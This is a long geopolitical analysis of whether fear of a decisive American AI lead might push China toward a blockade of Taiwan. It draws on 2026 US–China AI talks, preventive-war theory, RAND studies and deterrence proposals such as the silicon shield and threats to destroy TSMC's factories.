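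With its controls on rare earths, Beijing had found a way to make Washington give ground without sending ships towards Taiwan. Anyone who expects a blockade has to explain why China would not first use these controls to the full. One partial answer, from Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, is that this leverage may diminish, presumably as other countries open mines and refineries. They also read the controls as a sign that China is increasingly willing to escalate. Withholding rare earths would in any case be a clumsy way to stop an American breakthrough, because a shortage would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as chipmakers, and AI chips already installed would keep running.

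There is less evidence of covert interference. US agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon had hidden itself in the networks of American power, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies it. The agencies linked the intrusions to a possible war and did not mention AI, but hackers who could cut off a city's electricity could presumably do the same to a data centre. No government or company has publicly shown that China sabotaged an American training run. However, such an attack might look like an ordinary fault, and a company that discovered one might not disclose it.

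### The talks of 2026

Beijing has also negotiated. When Trump visited in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. During the visit, Xi also warned of conflict over Taiwan, which he called the most important issue in US–China relations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Xi made a return visit to Washington in September. Citing the Chinese account of the talks, Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese version called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name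 for AI, so the title is not proof that Xi had come to believe in superintelligence.

The announcement left most details of the incident channel undefined. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

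Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more specific agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It also notes that Xi agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new agreement,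 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

By the start of December, the talks had produced a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue. Nothing they had announced would limit how capable American AI could become or how much compute American companies could use. Beijing had either not asked for such limits or not got them. The talks could make an accidental war less likely, but they gave China no protection against a decisive American lead, if it feared one.

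Xi's meeting with Trump provides some evidence of how Beijing responds to today's American lead. Washington announced its November chip rule three days before Xi was to host Trump. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The meeting still went ahead, and Xi said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve. On Taiwan, Trump told him that the United States did not support independence. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who considered that statement an important part of the meeting. Xi evidently valued stable relations, and perhaps Trump's words on Taiwan, more than a public fight over chips.

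### Official silence and signs of a change

American writers sometimes assume that Chinese leaders share Washington's view of AGI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither the United States nor China could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage, but he could speak only for the United States. Defense One wrote in 2025 that state-run Chinese media increasingly expected AGI by 2029, and considered what this would mean for Taiwan if the Chinese government believed it too. It did not name an outlet, and a state newspaper's report of a forecast by Elon Musk, for example, would not show what the Politburo thinks.

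Chinese leaders' silence about losing the race to AGI does not show that they are unconcerned. If Xi believed that AGI was near and that the Americans would get there first, he would have good reasons not to say so. He would be admitting that China was losing, and he might prompt Washington to tighten its controls or guard its laboratories better. If he were considering force, he would have even more reason to keep quiet. The public record might therefore look much the same whether he was unconcerned or very worried.

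American conduct could change his mind. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that faster progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and escalating rhetoric could force Beijing to reassess. Chinese officials can read Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. They may dismiss such talk as salesmanship, but that would be harder if American companies began to show that their AI could do most of its own research.

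Since speeches may reveal little, decisions that cost China something are better signs of a change.

| Possible sign | Why it would matter | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing lets companies import every foreign AI chip they can get | Leaders would be putting the next few years ahead of China's chip industry | Regulators keep most H200s out of the mainland |
| The state gathers chips from many companies into one or two projects | It would sacrifice applications to train a much larger model | No such project is publicly known |
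| Beijing stops companies from releasing their best models | It would give up foreign users to protect its secrets | Xi promotes open models, but the commerce ministry has proposed new AI export controls |
| Chinese negotiators ask for limits on compute, with inspections | They would accept limits on China in order to restrain the United States | The announced agreements concern incidents, risks and human control |
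| Party documents describe the American lead as permanent, or give a date for AGI | Officials would have to plan on that basis | The five-year plan mentions AGI briefly and ambiguously |

Chinese military writing that discussed cutting off America's chip supply specifically to slow its AI progress would be more worrying than anything in the table, because it would connect the fear of an American lead to the use of force.

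Any one of these signs could have another explanation. Beijing might allow in more foreign chips because Washington had offered better ones. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Beijing might also stockpile chips because it was planning a blockade for reasons unrelated to AI and expected to lose its foreign supply. Several changes within a few months, soon after an American advance, would be much better evidence that Chinese leaders feared a decisive lead.

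## When falling behind in AI would be a reason to use force

A Chinese leader who feared a decisive American lead might still decide against a blockade, because it could fail, harm China more than the lead would, or achieve less than some less harmful measure. He might also order one for reasons unrelated to AI. The closer Beijing already is to using force, the less fear of American AI it would take to lead to a blockade.

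### The chance of conflict without AI

In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and wanted to gain control of the island without force, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). They also thought that Beijing had no "fixed timeline" for unification, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, but it was describing a capability China sought, not a plan to invade.

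The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the agencies explained little of their reasoning in the public version. They released it while Donald Trump was taking a softer line towards China. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some China experts consider the judgement about 2027 faulty. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understate China's Taiwan strategy. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the evidence is secret.

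The assessment is less reassuring about a blockade because, according to Yang in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, it emphasises the difficulties of a landing. The agencies also expected Beijing to keep preparing for unification "short of conflict", which could describe a customs quarantine. A judgement about China's current plans also does not show what its leaders would do after an American breakthrough in 2028.

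Surveys of experts show a similar difference between the operations. In a CSIS survey of American specialists published in January 2024, about nine in ten thought China could carry out an effective quarantine and about eight in ten a blockade, but only about a quarter thought it could carry out an invasion. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, asked a broader group what China would do rather than what it could do. In early 2025 it reported that 65% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year before. The 65% is the share of respondents who expected an attempt, not the probability of one, and the question did not distinguish a blockade from a landing.

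Forecasting sites usually count an invasion of Taiwan only if Chinese troops land, so they would record a long blockade that ended in a settlement as no invasion. A low forecast for an invasion therefore does not mean a blockade is unlikely.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

In a preventive war, a state uses force now because it expects to be in a worse position later. The standard explanation of why a sensible government might choose this comes from the political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and he asked what could stop them from reaching it.

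Suppose China and the United States dispute something worth 100 points. If they fought now, China would have a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war would cost each side 10 points. China could therefore expect 50 from fighting and the United States 30. A settlement that gave China 55 and the United States 45 would leave both better off.

Now suppose both countries expect the United States to become much stronger, so that it could later force China to accept only 20. American leaders might sincerely promise to respect the original settlement, but nothing would make them keep that promise once they had the power to change the settlement. China would then expect 50 from fighting today and 20 from waiting, so it might fight. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither side is aggressive or mistaken.

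Fearon also showed that states can fight because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both enter a war expecting to win.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why large, rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous. In the example, the United States could make waiting worthwhile for China by handing over at least 30 points before the balance changed, in a form that it could not take back. If it could hand over only 10 points a year, a four-year shift would leave enough time, but a one-year shift would not. A slow American advance in AI is therefore less likely to cause a war than a sudden one, even if both lead to the same balance of power. The form of the concession also matters,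 because AI chips already in Chinese data centres would be hard to take back, while a promise to sell more next year would be worth little to a government that expected to be helpless by then.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars are usually started by a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. China fits this description poorly, because it is behind in AI and its military position around Taiwan has been improving. Copeland allows that when there are only two great powers, one that is just about equal to its rival may attack, since it has no other rival to fear. But his theory would give Beijing at least as much reason to worry about Washington as the reverse, because if China were about to overtake the United States in AI, the United States would be the declining leader.

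Japan's attack in 1941 is a common example of a state that fought because it expected to weaken. The United States had cut off Japan's oil supply, and Japanese planners expected their stocks to run down within about two years. But Japan could seize oilfields in the Dutch East Indies and use the oil, whereas China could not count on running Taiwan's chip factories without foreign supplies. China's gain from a blockade would therefore have to come from the harm it did to the United States.

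### A test for when force pays

None of these theorists uses the test below, which reduces the decision to five quantities. Each quantity is what Chinese leaders believe it to be, whether or not those beliefs are right.

- q is the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead if there is no blockade.
- q′ is the chance that it does so despite a blockade.
- L is the loss that a decisive American lead would bring China.
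- U is the political gain that China expects in Taiwan from acting now.
- C is the expected cost of the blockade, including the risk of war.

Without a blockade, China expects to lose qL. With one, it expects to lose q′L and C but to gain U. Force therefore pays if

(q − q′)L + U > C

Suppose a blockade would cut the chance of a decisive American lead from 30% to 20%, and that U is zero. The AI benefit is then a tenth of L, so a blockade is worthwhile only if L is more than ten times C. Believing that such a lead would be terrible for China is not enough to justify a blockade, because China would still face a 20% chance of it.

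Even a practically unlimited L would not be enough to justify a blockade, because losing a war over Taiwan might end the Communist Party's rule, just as a decisive American lead in AI might. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a blockade that lowers the chance of a decisive American lead by ten percentage points must raise the chance of losing a war by less than ten. Otherwise the party would be no safer, and it would also suffer the blockade's ordinary harms.

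The result depends heavily on whether Beijing is already close to acting over Taiwan. The table shows how large L must be for a blockade to leave Beijing better off.

| Cut in the chance of a decisive lead | If U is zero | If U is half of C | If U is 90% of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 50 times C | 25 times C | 5 times C |
| 10 percentage points | 10 times C | 5 times C | Equal to C |
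| 20 percentage points | 5 times C | 2.5 times C | Half of C |

When U is 90% of C, fear of American AI has to make up only the remaining 10%. Even a leader who considered a decisive American lead no worse than the costs of a blockade could then be persuaded to act. AI seems most likely to matter in this way, by leading China to go to war over Taiwan a little sooner than it otherwise would have. Statements such as "China would never go to war over AI" are therefore less reassuring than they sound.

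U measures what Beijing would gain by acting now rather than waiting. If Chinese leaders expect the island to give in later with less harm to China, U could be close to zero or even negative, however much they want unification. The American intelligence assessment suggests that they still hope for something like this, but it provides no way to tell how close U is to C.

A blockade that passes the test can still be worse than another option. Sabotage of American data centres, for example, might cut the chance of a decisive lead by only three points, but at a tenth of the cost. If L is 12 times C, the blockade's net value is 0.2C (1.2C minus C) and sabotage's is 0.26C (0.36C minus 0.1C), so sabotage is better. In this example, L would have to be nearly 13 times C for the blockade to be the better option. The same comparison applies to spying, rare-earth controls and negotiation. Some of these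 can also be tried first and abandoned, whereas a blockade would be hard to call off without humiliation.

### How bad a decisive lead would be for China

Fearon has since argued that the loss would be smaller than many people in AI assume. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND, an American research organisation, published with the University of Pennsylvania. China has nuclear weapons, and a country that can destroy some of its enemy's cities is extremely dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's AI is. North Korea has only 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

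To change this, Fearon writes, AGI would have to allow a first strike that destroyed China's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, nobody could rehearse the whole operation realistically, and the defender could add decoys. A missile shield would have similar problems, and an enemy could bypass it by smuggling bombs into the country or sending them into ports on underwater drones. Fearon concludes that a rival's progress towards AGI gives little reason for a preventive attack.

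His argument lowers L, since the United States could become far richer and better armed without being able to conquer China. It also raises C, because American nuclear weapons would make a war over Taiwan just as dangerous for Beijing.

Fearon mostly shows that China could preserve its regime and territory, but it could still lose a contest over something less vital. He describes a conflict between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more. He also accepts that the first country to exploit AGI might seize or hold marginal territory. Taiwan could be the hardest case for his argument, because if Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon make the island impossible to take, they would have a reason to act early even if they saw no threat to the regime or the mainland.

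Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, thinks that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts, so a mistaken fear for China's nuclear deterrent could be as dangerous as a justified one. He also suggests that Chinese leaders might not want to stop American progress if they expected to steal the results and put them to better use. A blockade would then interrupt work that China hoped to benefit from.

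Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear rival over ostensibly harmless research. They see a possible exception in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to have Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. But American leaders had photographs of the launch sites, while Chinese leaders would probably have to act on much weaker evidence about an American AI company's unreleased models.

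### When a blockade would make the most difference

The value of a blockade also depends on how soon Chinese leaders expect the breakthrough. If it is a few weeks away, a blockade would come too late, and q and q′ are nearly equal. If it is 15 years away, the United States could build factories elsewhere and make up much of the loss. The difference between q and q′ is probably largest if Chinese leaders expect the breakthrough in perhaps one to five years.

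A blockade could even raise the chance of an American breakthrough. Washington might respond by taking chips from ordinary businesses and giving them to one national AI project, which could for a time have more compute than any company would have had in peacetime. Washington might also abandon any agreement to slow down. Chinese leaders would have to consider these possibilities before assuming that q′ is lower than q.

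### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the best-known argument that Beijing might prefer to act soon. They argue that the military benefit of cutting off Taiwan will shrink once TSMC's factories abroad can work independently and meet more American demand, so if China is ever going to use Taiwan to slow American AI, it should do so before then. In August 2025, they thought the United States was unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

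They add that several political events fall close together. Xi Jinping wants his forces ready by 2027, and the party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028, and Taiwan's voters might re-elect a president whom Beijing calls a "peace destroyer". Some Silicon Valley executives expect AGI at about the same time.

In the test, building factories in America slowly reduces the difference between q and q′. Even if 30% of new chips still arrived, rather than 10%, the American loss of compute after two years would fall only from about 76% to 59%. Chinese leaders who did not act in 2028 could therefore still do great damage in 2030, so they have less reason to hurry than the idea of a closing window suggests. A belief that AGI will arrive in 2029 would give them a much stronger reason to hurry than a new packaging plant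 in Arizona would.

Other changes favour waiting. The military balance has been moving towards China, so a later blockade might be more likely to succeed. Chinese chip factories would also have more time to replace foreign machines and materials, which would reduce the damage from sanctions. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves mention China's weak economy, and the corruption scandals and lack of combat experience in its armed forces, as reasons for Xi to be cautious in the short term. A leader who expected those problems to ease would expect C to fall each year, and would have to weigh that against a shrinking benefit.

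The political dates are weaker evidence. An election, a party congress and some forecasts of AGI fall within two years of each other, but that timing does not make any of them a reason for war. A Taiwanese election could affect U if it convinced Beijing that peaceful unification was hopeless.

### *AI 2027* and the Manhattan Trap

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes the decision from the Chinese leadership's point of view. In the story, AI systems are rapidly speeding up AI research by August 2027, and the leading American company is about two months ahead. Hawks in the Communist Party say China can no longer win fairly. They want to invade Taiwan, or at least blockade it, because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

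China's leader hesitates because the Pentagon could quickly bring advanced AI into its command system, which would make a war over Taiwan even riskier than usual. He would rather have a deal, and would accept quite modest terms. But he thinks China would have to act against Taiwan if the Americans insisted on total victory. The two countries avoid a war over the island in both of the story's endings.

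The scenario illustrates the timing problem. The hawks propose a blockade in August, and by the end of the year the AI systems are far more capable than people. A shortage of new chips would barely have begun to matter by then. For a blockade to matter in time, the hawks would have had to propose it in 2025 or 2026, when most of their colleagues would have thought it absurd. As evidence about Beijing, the scenario is only as good as its authors' guesses about how Chinese leaders think.

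*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who supports an American race to superintelligence should expect China to consider attacking. Supporters usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If these assumptions are right, the Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited.

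They argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war if its rival does not realise how important superintelligence is, does not know about the project, or thinks it can still win. China's position in 2026 resembles the third case, since its companies still have a plausible chance of catching up.

Katzke and Futerman take their assumptions from the people they criticise and do not argue that those assumptions are true. Their argument therefore shows only that it is inconsistent to claim both that superintelligence would let the United States dominate China and that China would do nothing to stop it. It does not show that China is likely to attack. Someone who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence can consistently expect China to do nothing.

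The argument also fits a blockade less well than an attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military capability rose very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But a sudden rise would be over before a shortage of chips had much effect. The main attraction of a blockade is that it would not involve bombing the American mainland, which could make the conflict look easier to contain. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that against the months it would take for the shortage to matter.

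They propose an agreement between the two governments. They think the governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither builds superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to. If so, inspections that could prove neither was building it would be enough to stop both. Inspections would also address Fearon's commitment problem, because China would have more reason to trust an American promise if it could check it before the balance of power changed.

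### What players do in simulated races

Several groups have run games in which people act as governments or companies during a race for advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The facilitators saw races create instability. They also saw players repeatedly negotiate international agreements that were then hard to maintain.

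*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it.

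That result agrees with the theory, which predicts that people will take more risks to prevent a shift in power if they expect it to be large and lasting. But these participants were advising Washington. Players in such games also know that the game is about a breakthrough in AI, so they start with a belief that Chinese leaders may not share. The games are more useful for studying how a crisis might develop after both governments take AGI seriously than for estimating whether they will.

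### The case that preventive war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the question most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They set aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what governments would do if rapid progress continued. They consider three ways the pressure for preventive action could lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

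Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. It relies on four variables, quoted in Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark: the kind of shift in power that a government expects, how well the available attacks would work, what the attacker would lose by carrying them out, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway. Most of these correspond to terms in the test. The expectation of conflict affects L, because Chinese leaders would fear a decisive American lead much less if they did not expect Washington to exploit it. But none of the four covers what Beijing would gain in Taiwan. The probability of war over AI alone could therefore be low even if AI is more likely to tip a decision about Taiwan.

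Burdette and Demelash also find that war is more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. This counts against the usual argument about Taiwan, because the country most likely to have a monopoly is the United States. One plausible reason is that a government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might hope to use it to win with few losses. A government trying to prevent a monopoly would have to fight before it had either advantage. However, if China expected the United States to attack to preserve its monopoly, China might have a further reason to act first.

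Poor information is another obstacle. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. AI advances through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, so Chinese leaders could reasonably wait for the next one at every step. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, presents China as likely to be better informed, with spies following technical work inside American projects. Even so, knowing how one model performs does not show whether the next will give its owner a decisive lead.

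### Why the United States did not strike the Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States twice faced a rival about to acquire nuclear weapons. From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the only country that had them, and some American officers wanted to use that advantage. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a general who said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Since no defence could stop every bomber, it seemed logical to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off.

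Harry Truman's government rejected the idea. Many officials thought it would be wrong, and it was not clear that it would work. In 1949 a committee of senior officers examined a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack alone would not force a surrender or stop Soviet armies from advancing into Western Europe. The government also misjudged how much time it had. Only weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA had judged that it would most likely come in mid-1953.

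In the early 1960s, American officials considered ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. John F. Kennedy had an envoy ask in 1963 whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. Officials also discussed air strikes and raids by commandos from Taiwan. A State Department study found that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and that an attack might only delay China from getting one. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let the Chinese test go ahead than attack without provocation, and China exploded its first bomb the following month.

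Scholars disagree about what the Chinese case shows. Some argue that preventive-war theory wrongly predicted an attack. Others argue that the conditions for an attack were missing, since Washington neither expected a large shift in power nor had a good way to prevent one. The second view seems more persuasive for China. It works less well for the Soviet Union, because American leaders expected a Soviet bomb to matter a great deal and still did not attack.

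A decisive lead in AI would be worse for the country left behind than either of these bombs was for the United States, which could still deter a nuclear-armed rival. But American leaders knew exactly what they were trying to prevent, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than a decisive lead in AI. They still did not attack, so Chinese leaders would need unusual confidence in a forecast of a decisive American lead to attack because of it.

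Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes when the target had no bomb and no ally that would fight for it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons either, so whether Beijing sees a blockade as more like those raids or more like attacking the Soviet Union in 1949 depends largely on whether it expects American forces to defend the island.

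## What deters a blockade, and where deterrence fails

Governments try to deter attacks in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation afterwards. Both depend on what the attacker believes. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that wants fewer American military commitments, a threat's effect depends on how severe it is and how likely the other side thinks it is to be carried out.

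Most proposals for protecting Taiwan aim to deter an invasion. Some would do little against a blockade, which can begin with a few inspections and could slow American AI development even if Beijing never gained control of the island.

### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is supposed to work in two ways. China might hold back because it needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States might defend the island because Americans need them too. The shield deters Chinese leaders only if they believe at least one of these.

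China's need for Taiwanese AI chips has become a weak deterrent, because the American rule of November 2026 stopped many of the orders that Chinese designers could still place with TSMC. A blockade would still hurt Chinese manufacturers that put ordinary Taiwanese chips in phones, cars and appliances. But McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, thinks Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it believed it would otherwise lose the chance of unification. He considers the chips an equally weak motive for attacking, because China could not keep the factories running without American and allied suppliers. At least one Chinese economist, though, said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia.

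The American need for Taiwanese chips has grown with the AI boom, which should make intervention more likely. Goldstein (2026) worries about that prospect in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe for American protection, and he argues that guarding chip factories cannot justify going to war. His argument is addressed to Americans, but Chinese officials can also read it, and the more Americans agree with him, the less reason Beijing has to expect the United States to fight over chips.

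Dependence on Taiwanese chips could also make Washington more cautious. A president might accept a quick settlement that kept the chips coming rather than fight a war that could destroy the factories. McCallion argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would. He also thinks that Taiwan's faith in the shield has probably kept its defence spending low. If so, that faith has weakened Taiwan's defences, which are a more reliable deterrent.

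### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the silicon shield comes from TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers, which they say most accounts miss. TSMC's factories need Dutch lithography machines, which contain German lasers and mirrors. They also need American design software and Japanese chemicals. Each of these is a chokepoint, an input that comes from one company or country and has no good substitute. An army can capture an oilfield and pump the oil, but if it captured TSMC it would still need those suppliers. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

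On this view, deterrence works only if Chinese leaders believe that an attack would cut them off from things they cannot make or seize. Pham and Scholten argue that China would have a better reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), an academic study, examines international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method of recording which conditions applied in each crisis and looking for combinations that go with a particular outcome. The study concludes that spreading production across many countries generally makes war less likely, and that moving production home can make it more likely. A case study of the chip industry traces how this might work between Beijing, Taipei and Washington.

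The debate over whether trade prevents war is old. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* finds strong evidence that trade calms disputes, but notes that a country can also use another's dependence to coerce it. Countries that build complicated products together may have other reasons to stay at peace, such as shared allies, and it is hard to separate the effects of these reasons by comparing past crises. No earlier crisis involved anything quite like the supply chain for AI chips, so the conclusions about Taiwan rest largely on the case study.

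The argument is strongest against conquest, because it explains why China could not profit from capturing TSMC. But a blockade meant to slow American AI would succeed even if nobody used the factories again. Pham and Scholten accept that China has options short of invasion. They think chokepoints could deter those too, if governments made clear which Chinese actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. The deterrent would then be a threat of sanctions, and China might doubt that the Dutch, Japanese and American governments would all carry it out.

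Washington also weakens its threat to cut off chip technology by carrying it out in peacetime. Pham and Scholten cite Dale Copeland's theory that trade restrains a state only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. Since 2022, Chinese leaders have had little reason to expect continued access to advanced chips. By October 2026, Congress was advancing the MATCH Act, which would stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling China older kinds of lithography machines as well, according to Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. Each such measure slows Chinese chipmaking now but leaves Washington less to withhold in a crisis.

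Pham and Scholten prefer narrow controls that expire unless governments renew them. They admit this assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought the danger was concentrated in the next three or four years could reasonably prefer to keep China's chip industry as weak as possible now.

### Threatening to ruin the factories

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, made a more drastic proposal. Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. The United States and its allies would help Taiwanese engineers leave.

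The plan was attractive because it did not rely on American forces. China would face a heavy loss even if the United States stayed out, so Washington could deter an invasion without threatening a war between nuclear powers. For the plan to work, Beijing would have to believe that Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry, and that losing TSMC would hurt China more than gaining the island would help.

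Taiwanese officials disliked the idea of demolishing the chip factories. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said demolition was unnecessary because the factories could not work without foreign suppliers, so China could not run them even if it captured them. The following year, after an American congressman mentioned the possibility of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not tolerate anyone destroying Taiwanese facilities.

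Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that the threat is credible. If Washington advised Taiwan to destroy its factories, the Taiwanese might conclude that American help was not coming. Carrying out the threat could break public morale, and Beijing could claim it had tried to save an industry that "separatists" had burned down. The United States would also have less reason to fight for an island that had lost its chip industry. Yadav and Reason think it more believable that Taiwan would quietly disable key equipment as a last resort.

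Critics in the United States raised further problems. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and suggests an embargo on chips for China instead. The US Army War College's *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2* recounts that Eric Chan disputed much of the plan in a response to the journal. Yadav and Reason cite him when they argue that Chinese leaders care much more about Taiwan's political status than about its factories.

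These objections all assume that China wants to use the factories, or at least would be sorry to lose them. If Beijing wanted to stop American companies from getting AI chips, a threat to ruin the factories would not deter it. Beijing might even hope that Taiwan would carry out the threat, because losing the factories would turn a shortage that might end with the blockade into one that lasted years. The remote switches that ASML and TSMC reportedly have for disabling lithography machines would not deter it either.

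This is understandable, because McKinney and Harris were writing about invasion in 2021, when Chinese companies could still buy most of the chips they wanted and losing TSMC looked likely to hurt China badly. Their threat might still have some effect on Chinese leaders who wanted to take the island, keep its chip industry and slow American AI, since they would have to give up the industry to slow the US.

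### What a blockade would cost China

The threat of economic loss applies whether or not China wants the factories. The most detailed recent estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled several scenarios in February 2026 and estimated the national income lost in the first year.

| Scenario | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
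| Full air and sea blockade lasting a year | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Taiwan would lose 12.5% in the blockade and an assumed 40% in the war. A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, a bigger shock than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09.

In the model's blockade scenario, no chips leave Taiwan, and factories elsewhere cut production in line with the shortage. Output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and output of cars and household electronics by 30%. The scenario also includes a shock to financial markets and, as a stand-in for sanctions of all kinds, tariffs of 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and American allies.

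Most of China's loss would come from a chip shortage caused by its own blockade, and much of the punishment therefore would not depend on foreign governments' resolve. That makes the threat more credible than sanctions alone, which Yadav and Reason doubt governments could maintain effectively. But Beijing could reduce this part of the loss by letting chips through to Chinese factories, as some trade experts expect it to.

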